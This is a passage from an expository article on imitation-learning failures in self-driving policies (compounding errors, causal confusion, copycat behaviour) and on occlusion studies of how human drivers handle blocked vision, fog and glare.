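For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, the bound is an average of 10 bad steps per drive. At most one drive in ten contains a mistake, but in the worst case the mistake comes at the start and makes all 100 steps bad. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the car never recovers from one, the expected number of bad steps is about 5. Doubling the length of the drive raises the bound from 10 to 40.

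Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The policy first trains on ordinary expert demonstrations. It then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The policy trains again on the original data and the newly labelled states together, and the cycle repeats. After several rounds, the data include the policy's typical mistakes and the expert's corrections.

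The extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, we start with a drive controlled entirely by the expert and hand the steps over to the policy one at a time. Handing over step $t$ adds at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step, so the total over all $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

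With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, this bound is 0.1 bad steps if $u = 1$ and 0.5 if $u = 5$. A small $u$ means the expert can recover quickly, for instance by steering back after a 20-centimetre drift. No one can undo a collision, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound 10 again.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track where the kart could fall off either side. A simple controller steered the kart at a fixed speed, using a 25 × 19-pixel version of the game image. With ordinary behaviour cloning, more laps by the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15, although each round added only one lap of data.

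Both bounds assume that the error rate stays the same when the policy is in use, so neither covers a lens that has become muddy since training. If mud raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.1, $T^2\varepsilon$ would be 1,000 for a 100-step drive. Such a drive can have at most 100 mistakes, so the bound would guarantee nothing. DAgger could train on muddy images, but an expert who labels them from the image alone may not be able to see what is behind the mud either.

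The quadratic bound is also a worst case, and behaviour cloning can do better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies a version that uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The paper proves that this version's total error grows at most in proportion to $T$, without any expert labels beyond the original recordings. This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the policy uses the same network at every step, and some setting of that network would reproduce the expert exactly.

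The last condition can fail when mud covers an outside camera but the driver recording the training data can still see clearly, because some of the driver's actions then depend on things the camera can't capture.

Steering adds another difficulty because it is continuous, so a policy's command almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning*, a 2025 theory paper, covers this case.

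*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* shows that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that is stable on its own, because of feedback between the system and an imperfect policy. For example, if a policy overcorrects every deviation so that the car ends up 10% further off on the other side each time, a deviation of 1 millimetre would grow to almost 14 metres after 100 corrections.

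The same paper finds that expert data covering a wide enough range of states avoids this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes collecting such exploratory data as one remedy. Its other remedy is action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions at a time. This weakens the feedback, but in a car it would also delay the response to anything that appeared during the sequence.

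### A network gives an answer for any image

The training loss directly constrains a network's output only on the images in its training data. On other images, the output depends on how the learned formula happens to extrapolate, and the network can still assign it very high confidence.

Suppose that a network estimates whether the lane ahead is clear, and that it has learned to use the brightness $b$ of one patch of the image. It computes a score $z = (b-100)/10$ and converts it into a probability:

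$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If brightness ranged from 80 to 120 in training, $p$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.88. Low sun that raises the brightness to 250 gives $z = 15$ and a probability above 0.999999 that the lane is clear, so the car would drive on. Dried mud that lowers the brightness to 20 gives $z = -8$ and a probability of about 0.0003, so the car would brake. The network is more confident in both cases than on any training image, although neither image shows whether the lane is clear.

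Real driving networks use many features and aren't always overconfident on unfamiliar images, but a probability near 1 doesn't prove that an image resembles the training data. Similarly, when a policy chooses between candidate paths, their probabilities add up to 1 even if every path is dangerous. A policy that outputs only a steering command gives no indication of confidence.

### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

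A policy can also match the expert's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light is on in almost every recorded frame with braking, the rule "brake when the light is on" fits the data well, and the network can detect the light more easily than a pedestrian.

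A policy trained with the dashboard in view can learn to brake when the brake light is on, rather than when a pedestrian is ahead. The light comes on only after the car brakes, so when this policy controls the car, it never starts braking. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered drives well despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the brake-light thought experiment in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the extra number predicted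 the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played.

Held-out recordings can't reveal this kind of error, because the expert is still driving and the light still comes on when the expert brakes. An experimenter could reveal it by switching the light on by hand, which would show that the light doesn't affect the expert's braking.

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose works in a similar way. They train one network to act on many different subsets of its inputs, then either test those subsets in the task or ask an expert about the cases where the subsets lead to the most different actions. In the two control tasks, testing subsets identified the true causes within tens of attempts. With image input, the method must first separate each picture into meaningful factors. They had not tested it on realistic driving.

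Unusual conditions can also remove a misleading cue that a policy relies on. For example, a policy trained almost entirely on drives behind other traffic might learn to stay in lane by following the car in front rather than the lane markings. It could drive well until fog hid that car, then fail even if the nearest markings were still visible.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, analyse a related error that comes from hidden disturbances. A steady crosswind, for instance, might push a car sideways for several seconds, so the recorded path includes movement that the driver didn't choose. If the past few seconds reveal this drift, behaviour cloning learns

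$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[u_t \mid h_t],$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action, $h_t$ is the history up to that moment, $\pi_h$ is the best imitation of the driver's intended action, and $u_t$ is the disturbance. The last term is the expected disturbance given the history. It isn't zero, so the policy copies the drift along with the driving, and further recordings of the same kind wouldn't remove it. Shao and colleagues propose a correction that works if the disturbance is independent of its value some number of steps earlier, but their tests didn't involve driving.

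### Repeating the last action

A driver's action usually changes very little from one frame to the next. In the 100 hours of simulated driving used in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the squared difference between consecutive actions was below 0.001 in 68.8% of steps and reached 0.1 in only 9.0%. A policy can therefore predict most actions correctly by repeating the previous one.

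Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They give the example of a driver who waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. If the wait lasts 20 seconds and the recording continues for another 10, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in only one of 300 frames. But when that policy controls the car, it repeats its own braking and never moves off.

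A policy can copy its previous action only if it can infer that action from its input. A single image usually doesn't show whether the car was accelerating or braking, but a series of images can. Adding past frames should help a policy, but it also makes the shortcut of copying the previous action available.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot-control tasks by measuring how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and in the Hopper task the prediction error was about one-eighth as large. Some policies for a running robot never started moving.

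In five of the six tasks, policies given two frames still did better than those given one, despite the copying. Wen and colleagues then trained the policies to discard information about the previous action unless it helped to predict the next one. In a walking task, this raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. They report no significant improvement yet for policies that work from images.

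Giving a policy information about the past can make it perform worse in simulated driving. De Haan and colleagues reprint other researchers' comparison of two policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than the one that didn't, but it drove 54% as far and averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though collision counts varied widely between runs. Mallak and Maalouf's 16-frame transformer also performed worse than their single-frame one.

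Chuang and colleagues found the opposite in the CARLA simulator when they compared a single-frame policy with one that also used six past frames. In dense traffic, with the town and weather from training, the single-frame policy completed an average of 13 of 100 attempts and the multi-frame policy 34. Neither received the car's speed as an input, which put the single-frame policy at a particular disadvantage. In unfamiliar weather and dense traffic, the past frames made almost no difference, with an average of 6.0 successes against 5.7. Many of the multi-frame policy's failures came from stopping for an obstacle and never starting again.

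They then tested directly whether that policy was copying. They took recorded moments at which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one. The view of the road ahead stayed the same, but the car now appeared to be standing still. In 40.88% of cases, the policy switched from driving to stopping, although nothing in the scene required a stop.

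This is strong evidence that the policy based many decisions on its apparent motion. But the percentage isn't a failure rate on the road, because a moving car would never record seven identical frames.

Chuang and colleagues reduced the figure to 16.18% with a different network design. One part processes the past frames and learns to predict how the action will change, so information about the previous action helps it little. Another part combines the result with the current image and chooses the action. This version completed 52 of the 100 attempts in dense traffic. In unfamiliar weather, it had 19.0 successes, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary multi-frame policy.

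### Why copying is dangerous behind a blocked view

When a splash covers a camera, the last clear frames are often the best evidence of what is ahead, and human drivers also rely on what they saw a moment ago. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its last clear frame shows a stopped lorry 60 metres away. Two seconds later, the lorry is 30 metres away. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 22.5 metres, so the car has to start braking within the next half-second. A policy that retains information about the lorry can brake in time, but a copycat policy can use the same frames to infer the car's steady speed and maintain it until the car hits the lorry.

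Ordinary training does little to teach a policy to remember a hidden lorry from earlier frames. While the view is clear, the lorry is visible in the current image, so remembering it barely reduces the loss. But repeating the previous action is nearly correct in most frames.

The design by Chuang and colleagues might not solve the problem of a blocked camera, because it relies heavily on the current image. When they removed that image from the input to the part that chooses the action, the car failed every attempt, even after they had trained a controller to use the history features alone. Their test with repeated frames removed the history but kept the current view. A test of memory would need to cover the current frame and leave the earlier ones intact, as a blocked camera does.

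### Testing for copying with new destinations

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a closed-loop benchmark from Waymo's recordings. The benchmark gives the planner maps and the tracked positions of vehicles instead of camera images, so it tests planning separately from perception. The planner, MTR, was trained on about 487,000 recorded scenes. It uses one second of history to predict six possible paths for the next eight seconds.

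For each of 3,888 test scenes, software generated additional destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, which produced about 9,096 cases. The same second of past motion leads to several destinations, so extending that motion can't be right for all of them.

MTR reached the original destinations in 51.0% of scenes, but its success rate fell to 20.6% in the expanded set. Part of this drop occurred because the planner always followed its most probable path, whatever the destination. When the software selected whichever of the six paths ended nearest the destination, the rate rose to 30.8%. In another 44.7% of cases, the car didn't crash or leave the road but never reached its destination.

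Even with six paths to choose from, the planner often had no suitable one. Copying could explain this, but so could the small influence of less common manoeuvres on the average loss. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What larger datasets and reinforcement learning change

More recordings help most when they add situations that the earlier ones lacked. In Mallak and Maalouf's 2026 experiments, extra drives in the same season helped only slightly. The 2025 theory of continuous actions suggests that wider coverage can limit compounding errors. Wider coverage also leaves fewer images on which the network's output is arbitrary. It helps much less with misleading cues that appear in every recording, such as the brake light or the previous action.

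Reinforcement learning addresses compounding errors and the copying of past actions more directly, because the policy trains in the states its own actions lead to. A policy that never moves off at a green light can predict a recorded driver's actions almost perfectly, but under reinforcement learning it earns no reward for reaching its destination. A large penalty for crashes can also make rare events count for more than they do when errors are averaged over recorded frames.

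Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding reinforcement learning to their planner. The table shows the percentage of cases in the expanded set that ended in each outcome.

| Training | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| Both | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

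The combined version almost never got stuck, and it reached its destination far more often. But it also crashed or left the road in 49.1% of cases, twice as often as the planner trained only by imitation. Cars that keep moving have more opportunities to crash, which may explain part of the increase. Making the penalties for collisions and leaving the road five times as large, instead of using equal weights, reduced departures from the road from 26.8% to 23.9% but raised collisions from 23.0% to 27.3%.

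Some of the improvement in reaching destinations may also be unrelated to copying, because the combined version received the destination as an input, while the imitation planner could only offer six paths for the software to choose from. Both versions that used reinforcement learning trained for only ten passes through their data, so longer training or a better reward might reduce the crashes.

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) report that commercial developers use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, but they include no controlled comparison to show how much each mechanism weakens. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also leaves open the question of how reinforcement learning benefits continuous control.

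A policy trained in simulation can also learn only from the conditions its simulator produces. Zhou and colleagues' simulator gives the planner the positions of surrounding vehicles directly, so the planner never has to drive with a blocked view. Training for mud or glare would need a simulator that reproduces their effects on the camera. Lambertenghi and colleagues' results with artificial raindrops suggest that this may be hard to do well.

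## How do people drive when they cannot see properly?

When muddy water covers a windscreen, the driver cannot see the road but still remembers the last clear view, feels the car turn and slow down, and knows how roads, other vehicles and wipers usually behave. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how well people drive with only this information by blocking their sight for short intervals. These occlusion studies come close to the memory test that learned policies would need, because they hide the current scene and make the driver rely on what came before it.

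### How far a car drifts during a splash

Suppose that the water covers the whole windscreen for two seconds while the car travels at 15 m/s on a straight road, and that the driver holds the steering wheel still. If the car's heading differs from the direction of the road by an angle $\theta$, then after $t$ seconds at speed $v$ it has moved sideways by

$$y = v\,t\,\sin\theta.$$

An error of 1 degree gives 30 × 0.0175, or about 0.5 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has 0.6 metres to spare on each side, so it would reach the line after about 2.3 seconds, or 4.6 seconds at half the speed.

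A car that goes straight from the start of a bend with radius $R$ drifts out of its lane. It is about $d^2/2R$ off course after $d$ metres, which is 0.9 metres after 30 metres if the radius is 500 metres. To stay in the lane, a driver who cannot see has to remember that the bend was coming and turn the wheel by roughly the right amount without seeing the result.

Braking limits the drift but doesn't prevent it. Braking at 5 m/s², the car stops within 22.5 metres, and a 1-degree error moves it 0.4 metres sideways. If the driver takes a second to react, the car needs 37.5 metres to stop and ends up 0.65 metres off course, just over the line.

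### How long drivers choose to go without sight

John Senders, a pioneer of human-factors research, developed the occlusion method. In Improbable Research's *Interview with Distracted-Driving Pioneer Senders* (2011), he recalls sandblasting the visor of a motorcycle helmet so that it let through light but no detail. A timer raised the visor for a quarter of a second, half a second or longer.

Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967) reported experiments on an interstate highway and a racetrack in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*. According to *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, they sometimes fixed the blind interval at 1 to 9 seconds and observed how fast drivers were willing to go. At other times they fixed the speed at 22 to 60 mph (35 to 97 km/h) and let drivers decide when to look. Drivers went slower when the blind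 intervals were longer, and chose shorter intervals at higher speeds.

Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues (2016), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited*, converted some of these results to distances. One participant, listed as J.W.S. and presumably Senders himself, covered about 30 metres of the interstate in each blind interval, whatever his speed. Driving that far takes 3 seconds at 10 m/s and 1.2 seconds at 25 m/s.

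They then ran their own experiment in a driving simulator that reproduced real suburban roads and highways in Finland. The screens were blank unless the driver pressed a paddle behind the steering wheel, and each press showed the scene for half a second. The 97 drivers chose their own speed. To encourage them to look as little as they comfortably could, the researchers promised an extra cinema ticket to the 30 who drove most accurately with the least viewing time.

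| Road | Mean time without sight | Mean distance without sight |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 0.67 s | 3.8 m |
| Suburban roads | 0.95 s | 9.9 m |
| Highways | 0.74 s | 15.5 m |

Drivers travelled four times as far between looks on highways as at junctions, but the time between looks hardly changed. It stayed between two-thirds of a second and a second because drivers slowed down where there was more to watch.

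The drivers also varied widely. On highways, the middle 70% had typical blind distances between 7.1 and 23.4 metres. Drivers who went farther without looking on highways also tended to do so on suburban roads (the correlation was 0.85). Some drivers crossed a lane marking only twice in the whole experiment and others up to 120 times, and those with longer blind distances tended to cross more often.

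A car moving at 15 m/s travels 30 metres during a two-second splash, which is farther than most people would choose to drive without seeing. On the simulated highways, only about a tenth of the drivers typically went that far, even with a prize on offer.

People can drive without seeing for longer if they have to. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* (Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström, 2021) summarises 57 occlusion studies, a few of which blocked the driver's view and did not restore it. In one of these, drivers in a simulated motorway curve with other traffic avoided a crash for about 7 seconds on average. In another, drivers on a straight road stayed within a strip about 5 metres wide for almost 8 seconds. That strip is much wider than most lanes, so some of those drivers would have been partly in the next lane well before then.

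Drivers choose to look back at the road sooner than they have to, which looks like a safety margin. In one study in the review, they looked again after about 40% of the time they estimated they had before the car would cross the line. Drivers also tend to underestimate how long they have until they leave the lane or hit something, so they usually look earlier than they need to.

Across the studies in the review, people chose shorter blind intervals at higher speeds, in narrower lanes and on sharper curves. Moving into the fast lane also led to fewer and shorter intervals than staying in the slow lane. The evidence on motorways is less consistent. The review reports that drivers accept longer blind intervals there than on urban or rural roads, but in the 2016 simulator study they accepted shorter ones on highways than in the suburbs.

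In most of these experiments, drivers had a clear view between blind intervals. In *Attentional Demand as a Measure of the Influence of Visibility Conditions* (Farber and Gallagher, 1972), however, six drivers wore darkened goggles as well as a helmet with a translucent shield. They steered through a slalom course at a fixed 30 or 45 mph and pressed a foot switch for each half-second look. They looked more often with darker goggles, and the effect was stronger at the higher speed. So people seem to compensate for a poor view by looking more, at least when they can't slow down.

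A real splash usually leaves part of the windscreen and the side windows clear, while many of the occlusion devices used in these experiments block the driver's whole view. But a splash arrives without warning, whereas participants knew that their view would be blocked and could prepare. The participants were also concentrating on the road, unlike someone who suddenly has to take over from an automated system.

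### Looking again when uncertainty grows

Senders and colleagues explained their results by proposing that when drivers can't see, they rely on what they expect the scene to be and grow less certain about it. They become unsure of the traffic and road ahead, and also of the car's own position, because bumps and gusts push it off course. When their total uncertainty becomes too large, they look again.

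Kujala and colleagues wrote a version of this as an equation in their 2016 paper. Let $D$ be the number of things per metre of road that a driver needs to keep track of, such as a bend or a car approaching a junction. At speed $v$, the uncertainty after $t$ seconds without sight is

$$U = D\,v\,t.$$

The driver looks again when $U$ reaches a personal limit, $U_{\max}$. Since $v\,t$ is the distance travelled, the blind distance is $U_{\max}/D$. For example, a driver with a limit of 1.5 would drive 15 metres without looking on a highway with $D = 0.1$ and 10 metres on a suburban road with $D = 0.15$.

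This explains why the blind distance doesn't depend on speed, as with J.W.S., and why a driver with a high limit goes further than others on every kind of road. It also predicts shorter distances on winding roads. On the suburban routes, the average blind distance in metres was roughly $10.7 - 9.1W$, where $W$ measures how far the road bends sideways per metre. At a tight corner, where $W = 0.4$, the distance is about 7 metres. But winding explained only 23% of the variation in these distances, so other features of the road must matter too.

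The equation also fails for a stationary car, because it makes uncertainty depend only on distance travelled. A driver waiting at a crossing with a covered windscreen would become less sure every second about whether someone had stepped out, but in the equation the uncertainty would never grow.

How people steer while they can't see is better evidence that they picture the hidden scene than when they choose to look. A simple habit, such as looking sooner on bends and at junctions, could produce much the same intervals between looks, but it wouldn't determine where they steer. The 2021 review describes findings that experienced drivers can carry out simple steering manoeuvres with intermittent sight and are better than novices at estimating where the car is during a blind interval. They could still be carrying out a movement planned before they lost sight, rather than updating a picture of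 the road as they go.

Drivers who cannot see properly rely partly on preparation. In the simulator experiments reported in *Drivers' Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios*, drivers gathered information about the road and anticipated what was coming before they blocked their own view. This preparation can fail if drivers are thinking about something else. According to the 2021 review, drivers noticed hazards less well when they had to do another visual task during the interruption than when they only had to wait for their sight to return.

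### The active-inference model

The uncertainty account explains when a driver looks, but not how the driver weighs looking against making progress along the route. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulated driver that makes this trade-off using active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience. Half of the paper's authors work at Waymo.

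The simulated driver compares plans, each of which is a sequence of actions for the next four seconds. It chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log P(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the road, part of which the driver can't see, and $o$ is what the driver would observe. $Q$ describes the driver's beliefs about what will happen under the plan, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over those beliefs.

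$P(o)$ describes the driver's preferences by giving a high probability to observations the driver wants, such as travelling near the speed limit, and a very low one to a collision. A plan has a high pragmatic value if it is expected to lead to observations the driver wants. Its epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions, here the driver's beliefs before and after an observation.

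Both values have the same units, so the simulated driver can trade one for the other. Suppose that it believes there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked bus. A clear view behind the bus would settle the question, and its epistemic value is

$$-0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.8\ln 0.8 \approx 0.50.$$

The preferred speed is 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so driving at 9 m/s for one time step lowers the pragmatic value by $1^2/2 = 0.5$. On these numbers, finding out about the pedestrian is worth one step at 9 m/s. (The simulation also scores the pedestrian's position, so its own epistemic values are much larger.)

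The simulated driver repeats the following steps five times a second:

1. It starts with a large set of guesses about the state of the road. If it believes there is a 20% chance of a pedestrian, one guess in five includes one.
2. It generates many candidate plans.
3. It plays each plan forward from these guesses to predict what it would observe.
4. It calculates $G$ for each plan.
5. It keeps the best plans, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats the scoring a set number of times.
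6. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan.
7. It compares its guesses with what it now observes and gives more weight to those that fit.

Engström and colleagues first tested the model on the parked bus. When the simulated driver had a 20% belief that a pedestrian was behind the bus, it slowed down, then sped up again once it could see that nobody was there. When they allowed it to move sideways, it also moved to the left of its lane and could see behind the bus after about 2 seconds instead of 3. It moved left because the model assigns value to a better view, and nobody had programmed the manoeuvre itself.

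When they then made the simulated driver certain that there was no pedestrian, it neither slowed down nor moved over, because it had nothing to learn. They compare this behavior to that of a novice who doesn't yet know where pedestrians tend to appear, or a drunk driver who is too sure of the road.

In the second test, the simulated driver drove along a straight, empty road and had a reason to look away, as if texting. Small random steering disturbances pushed the car off course, and the driver couldn't see the car's position while looking away. It grew less certain of that position until looking at the road was worth more than texting. It drove more slowly than it did without a distraction, wandered more within its lane and made more large steering corrections, as people do. When Engström and colleagues narrowed the lane from 3 to 2.5 metres, it slowed down and looked away for shorter periods,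 like people in occlusion studies.

The model's results match human behavior only in direction. Engström and colleagues set the parameters by hand, did not fit them to human data, and based the summary figures on ten 30-second runs per condition. The simulated driver unrealistically takes in everything in a single 0.2-second look, has no peripheral vision, and always detects when it has crossed a lane boundary, as if there were a rumble strip. The researchers also built in information about the possible pedestrian behind the bus and the car's response to steering. The model shows how a driver could use such knowledge, but not where people get it.

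Neither test involved a dirty windscreen, although the equation can cover one. The epistemic value can also be written as

$$\mathcal{H}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\,\mathcal{H}\big[P(o\mid s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about what the driver will observe, and the second is the part of it that comes from an unreliable view. If smeared glass gave the wrong impression of whether a pedestrian was there one time in five, the epistemic value of looking would fall from 0.50 to 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13. Through opaque mud it would be zero, since the driver would see mud in either case. Switching on the wipers would then be worth more than continuing to stare at the glass. In both of Engström and colleagues' tests, the second term was zero.

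### What a driver knows during a splash

A driver hit by a splash can use several pieces of knowledge, and the experimental support for them varies.

The best-supported conclusion is that slowing down gives drivers more time. Drivers in the study by Senders and colleagues slowed down when they had to go longer without seeing the road, and those in the study by Kujala and colleagues slowed down at junctions and on bends. This works because, in the drift calculation, halving the speed doubles the time before the car reaches the line.

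There is also fairly good evidence that drivers rely on the road continuing in a typical way. They drive further without looking when the road is straighter and wider, and experienced drivers can steer through simple manoeuvres when they can see only intermittently. But these experiments usually gave drivers a clear look at the road just beforehand, so the results don't separate general knowledge of roads from memory of that particular road.

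Drivers also act as if a vehicle still exists when they can't see it. Engström and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which drivers following another car chose shorter blind intervals as the gap to it narrowed. This makes sense only if they kept the hidden car in mind. The 7 seconds that people lasted in a motorway curve with other traffic suggest the same, although the other vehicles' predictable behaviour may have helped.

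Drivers plausibly recognise dirt on the windscreen and know that wipers will remove it, but none of the experiments described here tested how people decide whether a dark patch is mud on the glass or an object on the road. Participants in occlusion studies knew that the experimenter had blocked their view. Even drivers who know the glass is dirty may not see correctly through it, as experiments on speed in fog suggest.

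### Perceived speed in fog

Fog removes some of the cues people use to judge their speed. *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops* (Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle, 1998) proposed that drivers in fog think they are going far more slowly than they are, and therefore speed up. This became a popular explanation for crashes in fog.

*Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) argued that earlier experiments simulated fog incorrectly by reducing contrast equally across the whole scene. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. An equal loss of contrast is closer to looking through a dirty or misted windscreen.

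A simulator study compared fog with a uniform haze, matched so that the overall loss of contrast was the same. In one experiment, twelve drivers compared the speed of a hazy scene with that of a clear one, which averaged about 65 km/h. At the same speed, the scene seemed to move at about 94 km/h in severe fog and about 42 km/h in equally severe uniform haze.

In a second experiment, ten other drivers tried, without a speedometer, to reach and hold speeds they had practised in clear conditions. The table gives their average speed.

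| View | Moderate haze | Severe haze |
|---|---|---|
| Fog (distant objects fade more) | 77.3 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Uniform haze | 93.6 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

In clear conditions they averaged 85.1 km/h, so severe fog made them about 17% slower, while severe uniform haze made them about 19% faster.

Pretto and colleagues then created an "anti-fog" that hid the nearby road and left the distance clear. Drivers aiming for 60 km/h averaged 53.1 km/h in fog, 67.9 km/h in clear conditions and 104.4 km/h in anti-fog. They conclude that perceived speed depends on where in the scene the contrast is lost. Fog mainly hides the centre of the view and leaves the passing road visible at the edges, which makes the car seem faster.

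Both findings can therefore be correct for what was measured. Sudkamp, Korec and Souto (2023), in *The effect of contrast on perceived speed in a road-crossing scenario*, also report that drivers underestimate their speed when contrast falls uniformly and overestimate it when the loss of contrast depends on distance. *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired* notes that studies disagree about whether low contrast also makes two speeds harder to tell apart.

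The result for uniform haze is the more worrying one for dirty windscreens, because a driver behind dirty glass may underestimate the car's speed. Checking the speedometer would correct this, but the drivers in Pretto and colleagues' study didn't have one. The simulated roadside also had no trees, signs or buildings, which could help people judge their speed in real traffic.

The fog results don't mean that drivers slow down enough. The participants were trying to match a set speed, not choose a safe one. A car braking at 5 m/s² after a one-second reaction can stop within 50 metres only at about 64 km/h or less. At 70.9 km/h, the average speed in severe fog, it needs about 58 metres.

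*The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* reports that drivers more often go too fast and follow too closely in fog. If drivers in fog overestimate their speed, which should make them slow down, something else must explain this. They may also overestimate distances, so the car in front seems further away than it is.

### Crashes in sun, fog and dust

Crash records show how people cope outside the simulator, though they rarely include what the driver could see. Redelmeier and Raza (2017), in *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight*, studied 11,095 crashes from 1995 to 2014 that put at least one person in Canada's largest trauma hospital. They compared the weather at the hour of each crash with that at the same place and hour one week earlier and one week later. This controls for many other differences, such as road design, time of day and season.

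The sun was shining brightly at 2,487 of the crashes, compared with an average of about 2,259 of the matching hours in the other weeks. Bright sunlight was therefore about 10% more common at crashes than expected, and other weather was less common. Combining these two differences gives a 16% higher risk of a life-threatening crash in bright sunlight than in other daytime weather (95% confidence interval 9% to 24%). Clear skies at night made no significant difference.

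Redelmeier and Raza counted an hour as bright sunlight if it was daytime and clouds covered less than half the sky. They had no record of which way anyone was driving, so their result is not a measurement of glare. The increase was most pronounced in the early afternoon and wasn't limited to dawn or dusk, when the sun is low enough to shine into drivers' eyes.

Redelmeier and Raza list glare as one possible cause but favour a visual illusion as the explanation. They suggest that distant scenery looks closer in clear, bright air and the car seems slower, so drivers may speed up without noticing. This would fit Pretto and colleagues' finding that a car seems faster when distant scenery is faded, but Redelmeier and Raza had no data on speed.

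More traffic on sunny days could also explain part of the increase, because the comparison keeps the place and hour the same but not the number of people on the road. Redelmeier and Raza point out that the increase wasn't confined to weekends or summer, when people make more optional trips. Still, the largest estimated increase was among pedestrians and miscellaneous cases, as one might expect if good weather brought more people outdoors.

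*New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog* (Culham, 2012) cites statistics suggesting that fog doubles the risk of an accident, and describes an 87-vehicle pile-up in fog on a Canadian highway in 1999. A single multiplier covers everything from light mist to fog as thick as in that pile-up, so it is a poor guide to the risk in either.

*The impact of environmental factors on traffic accidents in Iran* reports that of 542,863 crashes, 1,508 (0.28%) happened in fog and 217 (0.04%) in dusty conditions. These counts can't show how dangerous fog or dust is, because they don't include how much people drove in each. If 0.14% of all driving took place in fog, the crash rate in fog would be about twice the average, but if 0.56% did, it would be about half. For dust, not even a rough estimate of the extra risk is available here.

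### Comparing people with machines fairly

The Iranian counts lack a measure of exposure, as do most comparisons between people and learned policies. Lambertenghi and colleagues' original network failed on all nine of its runs through mud, sun glare and raindrops. That result is not comparable to a 16% increase in human crash risk, because the first figure counts failures per run on a single street and the second compares the risk of injuries that led to hospital treatment.

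Researchers also record different failures for learned policies and human drivers. If a test car leaves its lane, the safety driver takes over and the run counts as a failure, but usually nobody records it when a person drifts over a line in the rain and steers back. In Kujala and colleagues' simulator, even the most careful drivers crossed a line at least twice. A fair comparison would test policies and people on the same roads in the same conditions and count the same events, including those that caused no harm.

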